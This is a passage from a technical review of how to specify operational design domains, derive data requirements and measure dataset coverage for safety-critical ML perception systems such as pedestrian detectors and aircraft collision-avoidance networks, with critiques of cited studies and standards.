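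People at Uber knew about the condition. The test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators had occasionally met people crossing between junctions, and their training covered such crossings. NTSB concluded that Uber should have anticipated the risk and had not managed it adequately. The six-attribute table also includes the combination: between junctions, night with street lamps, dry, person pushing a bicycle. But including it in the table helps only if every part of the system is required to handle it, including the hand-written rules that act on the detector's output.

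### Drawing the domain around recorded data

A team can derive the domain from data it already has instead of asking experts. The simplest way is to draw the *convex hull*, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses every recorded point. The hull often includes conditions that do not occur in practice, such as combinations of speed and altitude that an aircraft cannot reach.

Christensen and colleagues follow the data more closely. For each recorded state xᵢ they define a bell-shaped function, or kernel, αᵢ(x), which is 1 at that state and falls towards 0 with distance. They combine all N of them into a single *affinity*:

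α(x) = 1 − [1 − α₁(x)] × … × [1 − α_N(x)]

If three recorded states are near a new point and contribute 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, its affinity is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.76. The point belongs to the domain if its affinity reaches a threshold. The kernels are wider where recorded states are dense and narrower around isolated ones, so a single odd record adds little to the domain. Developers choose the share of genuine points they are willing to exclude, say 10%, and set the threshold so that it excludes that share of held-out records. If they know of states outside the domain, the procedure shrinks the nearby kernels until those states have a very low affinity.

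The team tested the method on two preliminary versions of a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, one that gives vertical advice and one that gives horizontal advice. The true domain was known for both, so they could compare it with the derived one at a million test points:

| | Vertical | Horizontal |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded states | 622,110 | 385,925 |
| Points accepted by the method that were truly in the domain | over 99% | over 99% |
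| Points truly in the domain that the method accepted | 59% | 46% |

The derived domain was almost never too wide, but it left out about half of the true one because large parts of the true domain contained no recorded states. More than half a million records can leave big gaps even when a problem has only a few numerical parameters.

In a second experiment, the researchers removed a region from the vertical system's records and tested whether each method excluded that region. The convex hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of the held-out points there. The kernel method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% when given examples of states to exclude.

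The method can reveal relations that no expert wrote down, because it leaves combinations that never occur out of the domain, but its results can be fragile when data are sparse. In an artificial test with five parameters and a fixed threshold of 0.5, the overlap between the derived and true domains, where 1 is perfect, was at most 0.029 with the default kernel width and at most 0.591 with a narrower one. Setting the threshold from held-out records keeps the share of wrongly excluded points at its target, but the results still depend on kernel width. Someone also has to choose the parameters and measure them, which is harder for street images than for flight data.

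Christensen and colleagues state that the main limitation of the derived domain is that it shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. It includes dangerous conditions that appear in the records and excludes legitimate conditions that nobody recorded. A team that used such a domain to show that its data are adequate would be making a circular argument. The JAAD videos contain no fog, so a domain derived from them would exclude fog, and the videos would cover that domain well even if the detector had to work in fog.

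The derived domain is much more useful when compared with one that experts have written. If the experts' domain covers conditions that the derived one doesn't, the team has to collect data for those conditions or narrow its claim. If a condition appears only in the derived domain, either the experts forgot it or the dataset includes unwanted data.

### Adding probabilities

In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) assigns each class of situation a probability of occurring. A list of permitted values does not show how often a foggy night occurs compared with a dry afternoon.

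Wiesbrock's example of a program that tells cats from dogs shows why this matters. The program is right for 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and the seller promises 90% accuracy overall. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, and at that ratio the accuracy would be 90.7%. Both testers worked correctly and both test sets contained every class, but neither result shows how accurate the program will be for the customer.

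Wiesbrock asks for the probability of each value on its own, and for simple descriptions of how attributes influence one another, for instance that fewer people walk in the rain. An algorithm then computes probabilities for the combinations. The pedestrian table needs only 24 single-value probabilities this way, whereas writing one for each of its 4,096 combinations would be impractical. The paper applies this method to driverless trains, building a railway line from segments of different length and curvature and then adding signals, roads, weather and other traffic.

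Developers can use such a model to spot when a test set has the wrong mix and to re-weight old results. To decide how finely to divide the domain, they keep splitting a class until the detector is about equally likely to fail on any example in it. "Adult on foot" is therefore too coarse if the detector misses firefighters more often than other adults. Wiesbrock admits that hardly anyone could apply this rule systematically, and recommends making the model as fine as possible. In earlier experiments that Wiesbrock cites, using even rough probabilities gave significantly better results than building test sets from combinations without regard to frequency.

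The rule still works only if someone thinks of firefighters, or at least notices a cluster of failures among them. A probability model can assign a class even a small probability only if the class is on the list.

Weighting by frequency can also hide harm to a group that *is* on the list. Wiesbrock imagines a requirement that a train miss at most one person in 100 million. If light-skinned and dark-skinned people were equally common, a detector that missed one light-skinned person in 10 billion and two dark-skinned people in 100 million would roughly meet that requirement on average. The remedy is to set the requirement for each group separately and use the model to find the right mix of the other conditions within each group.

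### Attributes that people choose and features that a model uses

All three approaches depend on attributes that people can name. Ryan and McDermid argue in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that this is a basic flaw, because a neural network works on arrays of numbers and has no concept of rain or a crossing. The conditions under which it actually works may have boundaries that no list of such attributes can describe. One of their examples is a painted wall that a widely used detector labelled as a bus. They expect that a more detailed ODD, more unusual test cases and more training data will fill a few more gaps at best, and may create false confidence.

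They also cite the fatal Tempe accident as a consequence of this mismatch. The accident report only partly supports this. The changing classifications fit their account, but the lost tracks and the missing goal resulted from ordinary design choices.

Pedestrian tests by Khoshkdahan and colleagues provide better support. The detectors they tested missed people with straight arms more often, and an engineer would be unlikely to include elbow position in an operational design domain (ODD). Alloula and colleagues likewise found that a model's internal representation was better than rarity at predicting which subgroups benefit from more examples.

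Ryan and McDermid propose starting with the human description of the domain and then probing the trained model to find out where it actually works. The results would feed into the safety analysis. Developers would retrain only if a gap is serious and they cannot deal with it more effectively elsewhere in the system. The approach requires translating the model's internal features into something a safety engineer can use, and each retraining may shift the boundaries again. Ryan and McDermid say they are unsure how feasible it is.

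Some existing methods partly address this problem. Describing the detector's own inputs, with attributes such as contrast and height in pixels, brings the list closer to what the network processes. Wiesbrock's splitting rule uses the detector's failures to determine which distinctions matter. For checking whether errors correlate with attributes of the images, Gauerhof, Munk and Burton suggest that algorithms can find clusters of images, so the team need not choose all the attributes itself. With enough labelled examples, this could reveal the elbows. None of these methods finds a weakness on inputs that the team does not have.

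The objection therefore counts only against inferring that the detector works in every listed condition because the data contain every listed condition. The list is still needed, and Ryan and McDermid keep it as their starting point. A driver or a rain sensor can detect heavy rain, so a regulator can forbid the system to operate in it, but nobody can enforce a limit that exists only as a region in a network's internal representation. People must also be able to recognise the listed attributes in order to go out and film what is missing from the data.

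## Turning the description into requirements on the data

Data requirements specify what a list of conditions leaves open, namely which images a team has to collect, how many of each, and how carefully to label them. Each requirement is a statement about the dataset that someone can check without training a model. In AMLAS, the University of York's method for assuring machine learning, developers derive data requirements from the safety requirements on the model. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) groups the data requirements under four properties.

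### Relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance

*Relevance* is how closely the data match the domain in which the system will work. Aerial photographs of roads are irrelevant to a detector that uses a car's camera, even if they show many pedestrians.

*Completeness* is how far the data cover the measurable dimensions of that domain, such as light and weather. The AMLAS guidance gives the example of a system that recognises 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of occlusion, which makes 16,856 combinations. According to the guidance, most practical systems will never have data for every combination, and developers must find the gaps and explain why each does no harm.

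*Accuracy* mostly concerns labels. The guidance cites work by Krause and colleagues on retinal images, in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists settled each label by discussion instead of by majority vote.

*Balance* is the distribution of examples over classes and over other features that matter, so equal numbers per class are not enough. The guidance cites a DeepMind model for acute kidney failure. 93.6% of its training data came from men, although doctors would use it for women too.

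AMLAS has no separate heading for representativeness, which is whether conditions occur in the data in the proportions set for the domain. Developers can treat it under relevance or balance.

For the town detector with six attributes, one requirement of each kind might read as follows. The numbers are invented, and a real team would have to justify its own.

| Property | Requirement | Check |
|---|---|---|
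| Relevance | Every image comes from the production type of camera, mounted within 10 cm of its production position | Recording logs |
| Completeness | Every permitted combination of light, weather and pedestrian type occurs in at least 20 separate drives | Count of drives for each of the 60 combinations |
| Accuracy | In a random sample of 1,000 pedestrians, at most 10 have no box or a box more than 10% too large | Second labeller |
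| Balance | Each type of pedestrian makes up at least 15% of the labelled pedestrians | Count of labels |

### When two requirements conflict

Suppose the team has recorded 100,000 pedestrians, of whom 1,000 use wheelchairs. To raise the share of wheelchair users to 15% by discarding other pedestrians from the data, the team can keep at most 6,667 pedestrians, including about one in 17 of those who don't use wheelchairs. If 40 drives each supplied one adult in fog on an unlit street, random thinning leaves about two of those adults. The data then meet the balance requirement for wheelchair users but no longer meet the completeness requirement.

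The team could add wheelchair users instead, but it would need nearly 16,500 more. Filming volunteers on a test track would supply them quickly, but the data would be less relevant because the images would not show the streets where the detector will operate.

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, encounter the same problem in a worked example, a stop-sign detector for British roads. They require equal numbers of every sign in the Highway Code, so they discard surplus speed-limit signs and merge the rare wildlife warnings into one class. They also require every viable combination of rain, fog, glare, light, obscuration and damage. Images of heavy rain are scarce, so they add synthetic ones, and someone must then show that the synthetic rain is close enough to real rain.

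Their images come from Germany. They propose to remove the signs that Britain does not use, but the remaining photographs would still come from a country that drives on the other side of the road, where most signs stand on the right. A rule about the type of sign does not address this difference, so a further relevance requirement about position would be needed.

Paterson and colleagues require training data to be balanced and complete, but they relax these two properties for the verification data used in the final test. The verification data should contain a disproportionately large share of difficult cases.

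### From a braking distance to a dataset

In their study of crossings, Gauerhof and colleagues derive the data requirements from the requirement that the car stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. The detector has to recognise pedestrians at 50 metres so that the car can stop comfortably, and it may miss one frame in five because the component that receives its output ignores changes lasting a single frame.

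The figure of 50 metres is twice the braking distance that the study's own assumptions give. The study assumes a speed of 60 km/h and braking that takes off about 20 km/h every second on a damp road, so the car stops in about three seconds and covers about 25 metres. It would cover 50 metres in that time if it did not brake at all. Either the figure is a mistake or it includes an unstated allowance of 1.5 seconds for detecting the person and deciding to stop. An error would be on the safe side, but it would affect the data, because the study requires images from a range of distances up to the one at which the car has to decide. How serious it is that the JAAD videos contain few distant pedestrians depends partly on this number.

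The study derives 14 requirements on the data from the car's requirements: five on relevance, five on completeness, three on accuracy and one on balance. The accuracy requirements are exact. A box must contain the whole pedestrian and may be at most 10% larger in either dimension than the smallest box that does. All five completeness requirements, by contrast, call for a "sufficient range" of something, such as weather, pedestrians or levels of occlusion, so two reviewers could disagree about whether the same dataset complies.

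Borg and colleagues adapted these requirements for SMIRK and deliberately removed the word "sufficient". Their data must include the complete range of environmental conditions in the ODD, all types of pedestrian and all distances from 10 to 100 metres. Requirements worded this way are easy to check but very hard to meet outside a simulator.

### SMIRK's chain from hazard to data

SMIRK's safety case follows two hazards down to the dataset:

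| Step | Missed pedestrian | Braking for a "ghost" |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement on the model | Identify pedestrians whenever the estimated time to collision is under 4 seconds | Reject input that does not resemble the training data |
| Performance requirement | Miss at most 7% within 50 m | At most one false positive per 1,000 images within 80 m |
| Data requirement | Include all types of pedestrian in the ODD | Include only non-pedestrian objects that may appear in the ODD |
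| Dataset | Eight human figures in 616 scripted scenes each | Five basic shapes in 20 scenes each |

A matrix links nearly all of the 20 data requirements to the requirements on the model, so an assessor can start from a data requirement and find out why it exists. Representatives of the partner organisations also inspected the requirements line by line, which led to two additions: the detector must work for pedestrians of any size and of any appearance.

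The thresholds have a weaker basis than the links. SMIRK must identify 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres. Borg and colleagues took the 93% figure from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance, then confirmed by experiment that SMIRK could work with it. Nobody calculated how many deaths or injuries a detector with that identification rate would allow.

The dataset takes up about 185 gigabytes. In 560 of each figure's 616 scenes, the figure crosses the road, from the left or the right, at one of four speeds, seven angles and ten starting distances. In the other 56, it walks or runs along the road, towards the car or away from it. The car never moves. The simulator supplies the position of every pedestrian pixel, so nobody had to draw boxes by hand. The internal test set has 139,526 images and the verification set 208,884.

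Scripts then checked the images against the requirements, for example by comparing the distribution of colours, which would reveal a batch of night scenes. The scripted pedestrian speeds do not quite match at least one completeness requirement. The data must show pedestrians at every pace from standing still to 15 km/h, but the scripted speeds run from 1 to 4 metres per second, so no pedestrian stands still. This probably does little harm, because the detector processes each image separately and SMIRK braked for the three stationary pedestrians in its system tests.

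The mix of people is a bigger problem. Borg and colleagues compared their figures with Swedish statistics and aimed for a mix close to that in fatal accidents, with extra women to reduce a possible gender bias. The last column below follows from the three figures they used for development.

| | Population | Accidents | Fatal accidents | Whole SMIRK dataset | Development data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
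| Children and young people (0–19) | 23% | 27% | 12% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Men | 39% | 31% | 57% | 50% | 67% |
| Women | 38% | 42% | 31% | 37.5% | 33% |

The comparison covers the whole dataset, but the detector learned only from the development data. Under the AMLAS guidance, developers must show that the development, test and verification sets each meet the requirements. SMIRK's development set contains no children, so it fails both the requirement to include all types of pedestrian and the one on fairness by age.

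The developers used different figures in the training and test sets to avoid leakage, but the simulator has only one child figure, which can't be in both. With eight figures, they could not have both complete training data and an independent test of every type of person.

### SMIRK's results by slice

The engineers who ran the final test reported recall for several slices, with and without the check that rejects unfamiliar images:

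| Slice of the verification data | Images | Recall, detector alone | Recall with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 208,884 | 97.9% | 96.5% |
| Within 50 m | 92,028 | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| Running | 58,267 | 98.7% | 96.7% |
| Walking | 149,617 | 97.6% | 96.5% |
| Cut off by the edge of the image | 1,031 | 84.0% | 78.1% |
| Woman | 69,291 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Road worker | 69,292 | 99.9% | 96.2% |
| Child | 69,301 | 93.9% | 93.6% |

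Borg and colleagues identified children as the most troublesome slice, showed that SMIRK still met its main requirements for them within the ODD, and concluded that it met all its requirements. However, their results imply that, with the check switched on, SMIRK missed 8% to 9% of the images of the road worker within 50 metres, which is above the 7% limit. The check discarded 2,762 correct detections, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of these were of the worker. The three pedestrian figures followed the same scripted routes, so each appears in roughly 29,000 images in that range. The published average miss rate is only 3.2% because SMIRK missed far fewer images of the other two figures.

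The detector recognised the worker almost perfectly, but the component meant to protect against unfamiliar objects then overrode it. His work clothes may be the cause, since the three training figures wore casual or business dress, but the test did not isolate the effect of clothing. The system tests did not reveal this weakness. SMIRK drove towards 25 simulated pedestrians and braked at the first opportunity every time, including four times for the worker.

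People at the edge of the image are another weak slice. The data must include different levels of occlusion, but on an empty road only the edge of the image can hide a pedestrian, and only 0.5% of the images show this. Without the check, the detector missed 165 people in this slice and 165 people within 50 metres. The equal counts suggest that these are the same images, in which case every person missed within 50 metres was only partly in view. The developers recorded the weakness in a log of known errors.

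The specification required that, in 99% of five-frame sequences, the detector miss a pedestrian no more than once. The test allowed 3% of sequences to fail instead of 1%. With the check, 2.3% failed, which is within the test's limit but not the specification's.

### What simulated images leave open

Borg and colleagues acknowledge that the scenes in their data hardly vary, apart from drifting clouds. Objects appear in an image only if a script puts them there, so the development images contain almost no objects other than pedestrians. Under 2% of these images have no pedestrian, and most of those show an empty road. A camera on a real street would record dustbins, posters, dogs and shadows without anyone having to add them. Borg and colleagues consider it an open question how to write requirements for such negative examples when the images are synthetic.

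The developers switched off the check for unfamiliar images at distances below 10 metres because it was too unreliable there. They attribute this to a shortage of close-up images in the training data. The dataset still met its distance requirement, which specified a range but not how many images were needed in each part of it.

They also gave all pedestrians the same radar signature and all shapes the same simple signature, and accept that better signatures might have changed the system test results. They expect their requirements to carry over to a real car but have not analysed this systematically, and they estimate that data management is one of the two stages that would change most. SMIRK is therefore good evidence that a team can trace a data requirement back to a hazard, but poor evidence of how much data a real pedestrian detector needs.

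### Where the performance numbers could come from

*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) tries to derive thresholds for lane detection from an accepted level of risk, which SMIRK does not do. Its example is a car that keeps itself in the middle of its lane on an American highway at 31 metres per second. The car is 1.8 metres wide and the lane is 3.7 metres wide, which leaves 95 centimetres on either side.

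The derivation starts with the requirement that the car leave its safe area less than once in 100 million hours. This leads to a limit on perception, whose estimate of the car's sideways position may be wrong by more than 66 centimetres for at most 143 frames in a row. The trained model must then reach an accuracy of at least 88.9%, a recall above 91.0% and a precision (the share of reported lane markings that are real) above 99.5%.

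The allowable error rate per frame depends almost entirely on how errors cluster. The study limits the probability of a failure lasting 143 frames to 6 in 10 billion. If errors in successive frames were independent, a model that was wrong 86% of the time would meet this limit, because 0.86¹⁴³ is about 4 in 10 billion. Such a model would be unacceptable because errors on the road are not independent, since the conditions that cause them, such as worn paint in low sun, can last for a hundred frames.

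Shahbeigi and colleagues therefore assume that the probability of failure grows by a factor of 1.05 with each frame, and derive a required accuracy of 97.3%. They then settle on 88.9%, citing other safeguards in the system and validation results, without showing how these make up the difference. Their limit on mean squared position error is also flawed, because it is given as 0.66 metres when a squared error is measured in square metres. Read as 0.66 square metres, it would allow a typical error of 81 centimetres. A reader can trace the derivation and find its weak steps, but it does not yet produce numbers that a developer could adopt.

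The study also describes failures that no such calculation covers. A gap in the training data can make a model fail every time a certain condition occurs, and developers have to eliminate these failures before release. SMIRK's matrix marks the requirement about repeated misses in five frames as unrelated to the data. The lane study suggests the opposite, because missing data are a likely cause of misses that persist from one frame to the next.

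Its most useful proposal is to divide the ODD into slices, or partial domains, such as sunshine and rain, and attach the performance requirements to each. The division continues until the partial domains together cover everything relevant to the model. Under this scheme, SMIRK's 7% limit would have applied to the road worker separately, and the system would have failed to meet it. The study leaves the requirements on the dataset itself to future work.

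### What laws and standards require

European law and the main technical documents for cars and aircraft all require developers to justify their data, but none sets a general minimum amount.

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems that learn from data. Training, validation and test sets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. They must suit the place and setting in which people will use the system, and developers must identify gaps that would prevent compliance. These requirements clearly cover three of the four AMLAS properties. They cover the fourth, balance, indirectly, by requiring appropriate statistical properties with regard to the people concerned. Because the requirements are qualified by "sufficiently" and "as far as possible", the developer must decide how representative, error-free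 and complete the data need to be.

Article 10 does not directly bind the maker of a car's pedestrian detector. Cars and aircraft have their own EU approval laws, and the Act requires the Commission to take Article 10 and the articles around it into account when it writes new rules under those laws. A detector that controls the lights at a crossing might fall under Article 10 itself, as a safety component in the management of road traffic.

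Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 to listed uses such as traffic management, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The current consolidated text of the Act gives the binding dates.

The most specific document for road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on safety and artificial intelligence published in December 2024. It defines a separate life cycle for datasets, much as older standards do for software. Developers specify the data, design and collect them, verify and validate the result, and maintain it after release. The specification does not set acceptance criteria, which belong in the safety case for the particular vehicle.

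The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out its expectations in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. Under objective DA-04, applicants write down quality requirements for their data, including completeness and representativeness. DM-07 and DM-08 cover verifying the data, and LM-16 covers verifying the trained model. The paper is guidance, but in November 2025 EASA began turning this work into rules by opening a consultation on NPA 2025-07, a first proposal for trustworthy AI in aviation.

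EASA had also commissioned Airbus Protect and two partners to find out how applicants could meet such objectives. The numerical targets in their final report, EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), are for performance: a word error rate of 10% for transcribing air traffic control, and 95% accuracy for spotting damage on aircraft. For data, the consortium identified more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, reviewed over 80 publications and tools, and tried the most promising on tables, images and speech. The speech experiments gave no useful results. No method could isolate even some of the factors, and every result needed expert interpretation. The consortium still found the methods helpful in combination, using the ODD to decide what data to collect and the trained model's behaviour to decide what to correct.

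## Completeness of coverage

Engineers usually measure completeness by counting. A *cell* is one combination of attribute values, such as "child, fog, night without street lamps". It is *admissible* if the combination can occur within the domain, and *occupied* if the dataset contains at least one example of it. Then

coverage = occupied admissible cells ÷ all admissible cells

The formula is the same for training data and test data, but the result means something different for each. If a cell is empty in the training data, the detector had no example of that combination to learn from, although what it learned from other cells may carry over. If a cell is empty in the test data, nobody has measured how the detector performs there. A team therefore needs both figures, and high coverage in the test data does not make up for low coverage in the training data.

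### Pairs, triples and full combinations

The six attributes that describe the town have 4,096 full combinations of values, and the description's two relations allow 3,584 of them. Each additional four-valued attribute multiplies the number by four. *Combinatorial testing*, a method from software engineering, sets a lower target by requiring only that every combination of values of any t attributes occur somewhere in the data, whatever values the other attributes have.

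| | Groups of attributes | Cells per group | Total cells | Admissible cells | Cells that one image occupies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs (t = 2) | 15 | 16 | 240 | 238 | 15 |
| Triples (t = 3) | 20 | 64 | 1,280 | 1,248 | 20 |
| Full combinations (t = 6) | 1 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 3,584 | 1 |

Because each image covers 15 pairs at once, about 20 well-chosen images can cover all the pairs. Those images cover only 0.6% of the full combinations, and they can also miss triples. For example, one image might show a child in fog by day, another a child on an unlit street in dry weather, and a third an adult in fog on an unlit street. Together they cover every pair among "child", "fog" and "unlit street", but none shows a child in fog on an unlit street.

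Software testers accept a small t because most of the faults they have studied involve only a few factors. Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues, in *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, apply the method to images at the car supplier Bosch. Their example is a child running across a junction, described by ten attributes with 11,520 combinations. One rule, that a wet or icy road always reflects, removes 2,304 of them. A free tool covers all 321 pairs of attribute values in the remaining combinations with 21 test cases, and all 2,217 triples with 73.

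Drawing 21 test cases at random instead left out about 28 pairs on average. Drawing 50 left out about three, and even drawing 100 sometimes left out one or two. These cases were drawn from the list of combinations rather than from traffic. Some values are far rarer than others in traffic, so it would take many more images from ordinary driving to cover the same pairs.

Gladisch and colleagues also measured existing collections, including Cityscapes. Cityscapes has no detailed record of conditions, so they used its 34 labelled classes as attributes, each either present in an image or absent. The training images covered 89.8% of the 2,244 pairs and the validation images 82.9%. Three of the classes never vary in the training images. Part of the camera car, for instance, is visible in all of them. An attribute that never varies loses at least two of its four combinations with every other attribute,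 so these three classes account for about 195 of the 229 missing pairs. Excluding them would raise coverage to about 98% without any new images. The validation images also contain no tunnels, which is a real gap because testing on them can't reveal a weakness in tunnels. A coverage figure is hard to interpret until someone has checked which of the missing pairs are admissible.

### How many examples a cell needs

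Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that a single training example of a combination may not be enough to change a model's behaviour, because each example shifts the weights only a little. In software testing, one test containing a faulty combination will expose the fault, because a program usually responds the same way to the same input. Lanus, Lee and colleagues therefore count how often each combination occurs in the training data. In pilot experiments on one dataset with several classical learning algorithms, uneven counts sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it, and adding data did not always remove the effect. There is thus no general minimum number of training examples per combination, and a learning curve for the relevant slice of the data is a better guide than a fixed number.

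For test cells the minimum follows from the claim the team wants to make. If the detector finds all n pedestrians in a cell, and these are independent examples, the highest miss rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a detector misses none of the pedestrians tested in a cell, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is 95% for one pedestrian, 14% for 20 and 6.9% for 42. To show with 95% confidence that a detector meets SMIRK's limit of 7% in a cell, a team therefore needs 42 pedestrians there without a single miss. Testing all 3,584 full combinations this way takes more than 150,000 independent pedestrians. Testing the 238 pairs takes fewer than a thousand if the team chooses them well, but each result is then an average over the other four attributes.

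For either purpose, many frames of one person from the same drive count for little more than one.

### A worked example from aviation

*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), from the German Aerospace Center, gives the most detailed coverage figures. It examines VerticalCAS, an experimental system in which a neural network advises a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes close. The researchers measure how much of the domain their existing simulated encounters cover. The figures therefore concern test data and do not show what the network was trained on. The EASA objective that the method is meant to satisfy also concerns test data.

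Five variables describe an encounter:

| Variable | Range | Bins at first | Bins in the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude of the other aircraft relative to one's own | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own rate of climb or descent | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| The other aircraft's rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to the closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice to the pilot | nine kinds | 9 | 1 |
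| All combinations | | 55,296,000 | 192,000 |

Their method starts with *grouping*, which merges attributes that describe nearly the same thing, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, before counting combinations. A merger can hide a distinction that affects safety, so the team recommends temporarily splitting the merged attribute to see whether new failures appear. With only five variables, there was nothing to merge.

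The next step is to find dependencies between variables. Some follow exactly from physics, and others are only statistical, such as a tendency for two conditions to occur together. If every possible cell must be covered, statistical dependencies do not remove any, because an unlikely cell is still possible. They can help decide which empty cells to fill first and, if the certification authority agrees, can justify leaving out very improbable cells.

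The exact dependencies then become *constraints*. One concerns altitude and time. In these encounters the other aircraft flies level, so the gap can close at no more than 3,200 feet a minute, or 53.3 feet a second. The study counts a vertical separation of under 100 feet as a near collision. With τ seconds left, a near collision is possible only if the difference in altitude is at most

h_max = 100 + 53.3τ feet, up to the domain's limit of 1,500 feet

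The altitude limit is 633 feet with ten seconds left, and it removes nothing when about 26 seconds or more are left. The other constraint removes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically, for example when one's own aircraft is below the other and descending. This constraint halves the number of cells, and the altitude limit removes about a fifth of the rest.

*Binning* divides each variable into intervals. The altitude bins are 30 feet wide, slightly less than the height of an Airbus A320, and the time bins are one second wide. The team would ideally use narrower bins where a small change matters more for safety, but used uniform widths for this demonstration.

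Finally they *counted* the cells that contained at least one of their 1.97 million recorded rows:

| | All 192,000 cells | Cells the constraints removed | Cells that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cells | 192,000 | 115,584 | 76,416 |
| Occupied | 6,455 | 4,454 | 2,001 |
| Coverage | 3.36% | 3.85% | 2.62% |

Coverage fell when the constraints were applied because the cells they removed were more likely than average to be occupied. The constraints removed 69% of the occupied cells, since many of the recorded rows showed aircraft that were moving apart or too far apart to collide. But the number of cells still to fill also fell, from 185,545 to 74,415. The script lists these cells so that the team can simulate a new encounter for each one.

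The low coverage is unsurprising because the team had run these simulations for earlier projects and had not designed them to cover the domain. The number of rows is a poor guide to coverage. Each occupied cell holds about 300 rows on average, probably because successive moments of one encounter fall into the same few cells.

Stefani and colleagues call their reduction conservative and state that it discards no combination relevant to safety, but that depends on what counts as relevant. If two aircraft are moving apart and the network wrongly advises one of them to turn back towards the other's altitude, the advice creates the danger, and the reduced domain has no cell for testing this case. Reducing two variables to a single bin each raises a similar doubt, because each remaining cell stands for 288 of the original ones (32 rates for the other aircraft times nine kinds of previous advice)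 and a single row is enough to fill it. If the other aircraft may also climb or descend, the fastest closing rate doubles and the altitude limit stops removing cells at 13 seconds instead of 26.

Measured coverage also depends on the choice of bins. Doubling the width of the bins in all three remaining variables would leave 24,000 cells before the constraints. The same rows would then cover between 3.4% and 26.9% of those cells, depending on how the occupied cells cluster. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that ISO/PAS 8800 requires well-defined coverage but leaves bin boundaries to each industry's standards or, where there are none, to expert judgement. Two teams can therefore both comply and still report very different percentages for the same data.

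### Hulls, spheres and densities

Other measures do not use bins. A convex hull around the data gives a clear boundary, but it also encloses any gaps in the data. If a dataset has pedestrians at 5 metres and at 50 metres but none in between, its hull still includes every distance from 5 to 50. The computation needed to find a hull also becomes very large as the number of attributes grows.

Another approach draws a sphere around each example and measures how much of the domain the spheres fill. This detects gaps, but the result depends heavily on the radius. For example, if the domain runs from 0 to 50 metres and ten pedestrians are between 20 and 25 metres away, the spheres cover at most 7 metres (14% of the domain) with a radius of 1 metre, and at most 15 metres (30%) with a radius of 5 metres. Adding up the ten intervals at the larger radius without allowing for overlap gives 100 metres,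 or 200%. Stefani and colleagues cite a comparison by Hirschle and colleagues in which sphere-based coverage exceeded 100%. With several attributes, someone also has to decide how many metres of distance are equivalent to a given change in brightness.

Hirschle and colleagues prefer *density estimates*, which smooth the examples into a continuous surface and show where it is low. These work better when there are many attributes. A low density may mean that the team has neglected a condition, or that the condition is rare or impossible, and the estimate does not show which. The estimate also depends on the amount of smoothing, much as the results with spheres depend on their radius.

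All these measures need attributes with a numerical scale, such as altitude and speed. They do not work for categories such as "wheelchair user" and "zebra crossing", which have no measurable distance between them.

### Coverage in the model's learned features

A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, its *features*, which give the image a position in a space. Engineers can measure coverage in that space even if nobody has labelled the images' weather or pedestrians. DataEval, a software library for examining datasets, finds images with fewer than a set number of neighbours within a certain distance. The default is 20 neighbours, and the suggested range in its documentation is 20 to 50.

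In its standard mode, the library adjusts the distance so that 1% of the images count as poorly covered. It will therefore flag 1,000 images out of 100,000 however good or bad the dataset is. The output is useful as a list of images to inspect, but not as a score. Because the list contains only images already in the dataset, it can't show that a group, such as wheelchair users, is missing entirely.

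Stefani and colleagues warn that a network can place very different inputs close together in feature space and similar ones far apart. If training never required a detector to distinguish a child from a cylinder, the detector may give both nearly the same features, and a dataset full of cylinders would then appear to cover children.

*Neuron coverage* looks further inside the network. It is the share of the network's units that respond above some threshold to at least one image:

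neuron coverage = units activated by at least one image ÷ all units

Neuron coverage adapts a common practice in software testing, checking that the tests have run every line of a program. A line that has never run may contain an undiscovered fault. The implication of an inactive unit is less obvious, because units have no separate tasks that a tester could check one by one.

### Whether coverage of the test data predicts failures

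The case for combination counts rests largely on an experiment with handwritten digits. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022), Cody, Lanus and colleagues trained a network on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four attributes: which digit it shows, whether that digit has a closed loop, how much ink it contains, and its region on a map where a second network had placed similar-looking images together. A test image counted as covered if all six pairs of its attribute values occurred in the training data.

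| Rotation | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 96% | 81% |
| 45° | 49% | 18% |
| 90° | 21% | 9% |

At every angle, the network did much worse on images with an unfamiliar pair, so the count is useful for identifying difficult test images. It is not a reliable way to identify safe ones, because at 90 degrees the network was wrong on 79% of the images that counted as covered.

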